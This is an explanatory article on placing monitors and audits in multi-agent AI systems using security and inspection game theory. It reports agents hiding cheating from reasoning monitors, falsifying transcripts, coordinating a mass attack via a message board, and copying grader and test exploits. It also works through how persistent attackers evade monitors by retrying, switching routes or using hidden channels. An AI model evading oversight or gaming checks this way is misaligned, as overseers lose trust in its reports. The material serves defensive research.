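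Quantal response drops the assumption that the attacker always makes the best choice. Better targets are merely more likely choices:

*chance of choosing target i = e^(s × Uᵢ) / (the sum of e^(s × U) over all targets)*

Uᵢ is the attacker's expected payoff at target i, and s measures how sensitive the attacker is to differences in payoff. At s = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as s grows the attacker approaches perfect rationality.

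The boaster gets 1 for a successful break-in and 0 if caught. If the company checks the wiki in 32% of runs and the others in 34% each, the wiki's advantage to the boaster is only 0.02. At s = 10, the boaster chooses the wiki 38% of the time, and the expected loss is 3.79 instead of the predicted 1.36. The company would do better to make the wiki clearly more attractive. If it checks the wiki in 10% of runs and the others in 45% each, the boaster chooses the wiki 94% of the time and the expected loss falls to 1.95.

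A tiny preference therefore doesn't reliably steer an attacker. Choosing s is difficult, though an operator could fit it to records of past attacks if it had enough of them. Kim and colleagues call for work on what security games can guarantee against weaker, more realistic attackers. Until such guarantees exist, the zero-sum odds seem the best default.

### What a penalty means for a model

A fine deters people who foresee it and want to keep their money. For a language model, a penalty is usually a training signal. When a check finds misbehaviour, the developer adjusts the model to make that behaviour less likely. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentive" only in this sense and does not assume that the model thinks about rewards. Stopping a run or resetting an agent limits the damage, but it deters only an agent that foresees the consequence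 and has something to lose.

Larger penalties may also fail to improve behaviour, because they can weaken the auditor's reasons to look. Economists study this in inspection games, where one side decides whether to comply and the other whether to check. Suppose an agent gains 2 units by cutting a corner and loses 4 if an auditor checks its work. The auditor earns 5 for each catch and pays 1 for each audit. If the agent always complied, auditing would be a waste, but if nobody audited, the agent would cut corners. The equilibrium is a mixture:

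- The agent is indifferent when the audit rate times 4 equals its gain of 2, so the auditor checks half the time.
- The auditor is indifferent when the rate of cheating times 5 equals the audit cost of 1, so the agent cheats 20% of the time.

Now double the penalty to 8. The auditor needs to check only a quarter of the time to keep the agent indifferent, and the agent still cheats 20% of the time, because that figure depends only on the auditor's payoffs. Agarwal and colleagues derive the general formulas:

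*audit rate = gain from misbehaving / penalty*

*compliance rate = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of flagging honest work)*

The penalty here is the difference between the agent's reward for passing an audit and its reward for failing one. The last cost is zero in the example, so the compliance rate is 80%. The operator can raise it only by changing the auditor's payoffs. For instance, halving the cost of an audit would raise compliance to 90%.

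Political scientists called this result the "paradox of penalties" long before anyone applied it to AI. In the laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, higher penalties did reduce inspection, but people also complied more than the theory predicts. Models in training may not settle at the equilibrium either, since the agent and auditor can keep adapting to each other's latest behaviour.

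Agarwal and colleagues trained a pair of models and changed the rewards as they adapted. One model wrote code or declined to answer, and the other looked for bugs. The share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 62% to 29%, while it stayed at about 60% with two sets of fixed rewards. Each method had only one full training run. On a different set of problems, the adaptive method still produced fewer wrong answers, but it declined so often that it solved fewer problems than one of the fixed methods. The experiment supports adjusting rewards during training, but it didn't isolate the effect of a larger penalty.

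The paradox also depends on the auditor deciding each time whether an audit is worthwhile, so an operator can avoid it by committing to an audit rate in advance. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study a principal who makes this commitment when auditing many agents, such as benefit claimants. In one of their examples, half the claimants are entitled to 1 unit and half to 2. Someone entitled to 1 can claim 2, but pays 4 if an audit exposes the lie. If the principal audits a share p of the larger claims, lying yields 2 − 4p on average, so honesty pays better once p exceeds 1/4. Doubling the fine to 8 would halve the audit rate needed, to just over 1/8. Das and colleagues prove that a larger penalty never hurts a principal who can commit.

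They also assume that when several equilibria exist, the agents settle on the one worst for the principal. At an audit rate of exactly 1/4, claimants do equally well by lying or telling the truth, so all of them might lie, and the principal's payoff is then 0.25. A rate just above 1/4 is well worth choosing because it raises the payoff to about 1.88.

When the number of audits is fixed, agents who lie protect one another by lowering each liar's chance of being audited. Suppose there are 100 claimants and the principal can run 20 audits, all of which go to the larger claims. If everyone is honest, 50 people claim 2 units and 40% of them face an audit, so lying isn't worth the risk. If everyone claims 2 units, only 20% face an audit, and lying is worth the risk. In either case, no individual has a reason to change. Das and colleagues' result implies that universal lying remains an equilibrium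 here under any audit rule unless the principal can run more than 25 audits. An operator with a fixed amount of reviewer time has the same weakness if many agents start to overstate their work at once.

The evidence on how models respond to checks is less clear. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes earlier training experiments in which a monitor read a model's reasoning and the monitor's verdict counted toward the reward. Under strong training pressure, models kept cheating but stopped writing down their intention to cheat. METR saw something similar without any training. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, so they tried to falsify them, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained some falsified content.

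Some agents had little to lose, either because their tasks were impossible and they expected to fail, or because they were near the end of their budget and had little time to succeed. Other agents recruited them for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' runs but might help the group. Threatening to fail such an agent's task is unlikely to deter it.

### Repeated attempts

The company's single monitor catches 36% of attacks, so one attempt gets through with probability 0.64. Suppose an attacker makes five independent attempts and an alarm stops only the attempt that triggered it. All five fail with probability 0.36⁵ = 0.006, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.994. If the first alarm instead ends the whole attack, the attacker's chance stays at 0.64, because the first attempt either succeeds or triggers the alarm.

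| Detection per attempt | One attempt | Five attempts, alarms stop one attempt | Five attempts, first alarm ends the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.994 | 0.64 |
| 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

An attacker with unlimited attempts will eventually get past any monitor whose detection probability is below 1, unless alarms have lasting consequences. A weak monitor whose alarms have such consequences can therefore be better against a persistent attacker than a strong monitor that only deletes bad messages.

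Many attempts fail without an alarm, because the agent simply ignores the instruction. Suppose a monitor flags 36% of malicious messages, and the agent obeys one in ten of the rest. Each attempt then triggers an alarm with probability 0.36, succeeds with probability 0.064, and otherwise changes nothing, so the attacker can try again. If the first alarm ends the attack, the chance that success comes first is:

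*0.064 / (0.064 + 0.36) = 0.15*

Without such a rule, five attempts succeed with probability 0.28, and the figure approaches 1 as the attempts continue.

If each success does further harm, the total number of successes matters too. When an alarm stops only the attempt that triggers it and the agent always obeys, five attempts produce 3.2 successes on average. Ending the attack at the first alarm cuts this average to 1.6.

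Blocking one email address does little to end an attack by someone who has a thousand of them. The company may have to pause the mail reader itself, in which case every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. If all five messages arrive before anyone acts on the first alarm, the chance of a success returns to 0.994.

The calculation also assumes a fresh random draw for each attempt. If the company draws once per run, an attacker can send one message through P→K and another through C→K in the same run. The single monitor can watch only one of these edges, so the attack is certain to succeed. Drawing separately for each message would lower the chance of success to 1 − 0.36² = 0.87.

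### Attackers who change routes

An attacker who fails on one route may try another. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) models an attacker who works through a graph of security controls, sees whether each attempt succeeds, and can switch to any other control within reach. After each failure on a control, the chance of success there stays the same or falls, and too many failures lock the attacker out of it.

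Each attempt takes time, and a later success is worth less. Tan and colleagues note that this time can instead represent the risk of a detection that ends the whole attack. An attempt of length ℓ then escapes detection with probability e^(−ℓ) when the discount rate is 1. Interdiction models convert between lengths and probabilities in the same way for monitored channels.

There are far too many possible plans to list, but the attacker's best plan follows a simple rule. Each available control has a score, called an index, and the attacker always tries the one with the highest index. For a control that leads directly to the target, the index is:

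*b × p / (1 − b × (1 − p))*

Here b is the chance that an attempt escapes detection, and p is its chance of success. For b = 0.64 and p = 0.1, the index is 0.15, the same as the chance of success before an alarm in the email example. A second control with b = 0.5 and p = 0.3 has an index of 0.23, so the attacker tries it first, although an attempt there is more likely to be detected. If that attempt fails and the second control's p drops to 0.1, its index falls to 0.09 and the attacker switches to the first control. For a control deeper in the graph, the index also includes the value of whatever lies behind it.

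Ignoring this flexibility can make a system look much safer than it is. In one of Tan and colleagues' examples, the attacker can take a direct route, which has a 0.082 chance of escaping detection and always works if undetected. Alternatively, the attacker can try to pass one control, with a 0.37 chance of escaping detection, and then try up to 20 others behind it. Each of those works only one time in ten but carries little risk. If we consider one complete route at a time, with one attempt per control, the direct route looks best and the attacker's chance of success appears to be 0.082. An attacker who instead starts with the first control and, once past it, works through the others has a 0.177 chance of success overall.

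Agent systems could easily have this structure. A planner that an attacker has already manipulated may be able to call 20 tools, and the attacker can try them in turn. A monitor in front of the planner would help against attacks through all 20.

The rule applies to series-parallel graphs, which consist of pieces joined end to end or side by side. The software company's graph is not series-parallel, because the channel W→C bypasses the planner while the planner has routes both through and around the coding agent. The problem also becomes NP-hard in general if some steps require the attacker to complete several branches. The rule also assumes that success never becomes more likely after a failure. That suits password guessing, but an attacker who rewrites an email after each rejection may improve.

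### Groups with a plan

When several agents cooperate, the attacker's choice is a group rather than a target or a route. Wang, Yin and An (2016), in *Computing Optimal Monitoring Strategy for Detecting Terrorist Plots*, study a planner who recruits from a network of suspects. The planner may choose any connected group, meaning one whose members can all reach one another through links inside the group. The plot fails if the security agency is watching at least one member. Otherwise, the harm is:

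*harm = sum over members of (own ability + δ × total ability of neighbours in the group)*

The number δ measures how much members help their neighbours. A larger group can do more harm, but it is also more likely to include a monitored member.

Suppose the mail reader, planner and coding agent have abilities 1, 2 and 3, δ is 0.5, and the mail reader and coding agent each communicate only with the planner. The company can watch one agent per run. If it expected agents to act alone, it would watch the coding agent in 60% of runs and the planner in 40%. If it allowed for agents acting in groups, it would watch the planner in 60% of runs and the coding agent in 40%.

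| Group | Harm if unobserved | Expected harm, 60% coding agent and 40% planner | Expected harm, 40% coding agent and 60% planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Planner | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Coding agent | 3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Mail reader and planner | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Planner and coding agent | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The worst expected harm falls from 2.7 to 1.8. No other odds lower it further, because one monitor can't watch both the coding agent and the pair formed by the other two.

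The result depends on knowing which agents can communicate. If the mail reader and coding agent found a hidden channel, they would form a connected pair that could do 6 units of harm. The company watches the coding agent in 40% of runs and never watches the mail reader, so the expected harm would be 3.6 units, twice the computed figure.

Wang and colleagues solve larger cases with a version of the double-oracle method. Finding the defender's best reply is NP-hard, but adding monitors one at a time, choosing the one that reduces harm most at each step, achieves at least 63% of the largest possible reduction. Assigning monitors with the probabilities they computed worked significantly better than ranking suspects by their centrality in the network. The model assumes that watching one member always exposes the plot, which is optimistic for agents whose separate contributions look harmless.

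In the real attack on Hugging Face, one agent acted as a planner for only part of the work, which it directed on the shared message board. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. About 700 agents joined the attack, and most of those active at the time joined soon after they found the board. Stopping the planner early might have slowed them, but many were following their peers rather than its orders.

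### Behaviour that spreads without a planner

Vaid tested how cheating spreads among coding agents. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code would fail, and the instructions forbade agents from writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents.

In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Among the others, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

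The comparison between neighbours can't by itself prove that one agent influenced another, because cheating and exposure both grew over time. Vaid's smaller experiments provide stronger evidence because they changed what otherwise identical agents saw. With one model, 44% of agents cheated when the team's record contained no accepted cheat, and 96% cheated when it contained one. An honest agent could not pass any of these tasks, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary work.

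In one experiment, detection alone didn't stop cheating from spreading between AI agents. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the others stayed in the shared record with the label "rejected". Of the 172 agents that saw a cheat there, 59 (34%) cheated themselves. A monitor that flags a bad example should therefore also keep other agents from reading it.

Warnings from honest agents about the faulty test also lowered the share of cheats in the networks after three rounds, to 12% compared with 30% without warnings. But when a cheat was labelled as accepted by the system, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. The operator should therefore correct the faulty test as well as the agents.

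Models responded to cheating very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. An operator should therefore test the particular model it uses. Cheating also didn't always last, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved to a second problem.

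Such behaviour can spread quickly. In a Google DeepMind experiment reported by the newsletter Import AI (2026), a group of mathematical agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 problems when one found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through the group's shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to pass the remaining 34. About 9% of agents exploited the flaw, 5% hesitated and then joined in, and 24% refused and raised the alarm. No placement model includes such warnings from agents, and an operator could give agents a direct way to report to a person.

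The best places for monitors depend on whether they must catch a planner or a spreading habit. A planner looks for a group or route with weak coverage, so secrecy and well-chosen odds of checking each place matter. An agent that copies its neighbour hasn't compared those odds, so speed matters more than secrecy, and the most useful places to monitor are those that many agents read, such as a shared record or library. Randomly checking such a store once an hour would have missed most of those 27 minutes.

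Agents can also go wrong together without influencing one another. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson separates behaviour that spreads between agents from behaviour that comes from a shared environment, such as a code repository or popular website. Anderson considers both less dangerous than agents that secretly coordinate toward a lasting goal, but thinks AI companies underestimate both. If one poisoned page misleads 50 agents, they may not exchange any suspicious messages. The company would have to check the page or notice that the agents had all changed their behaviour after reading it.
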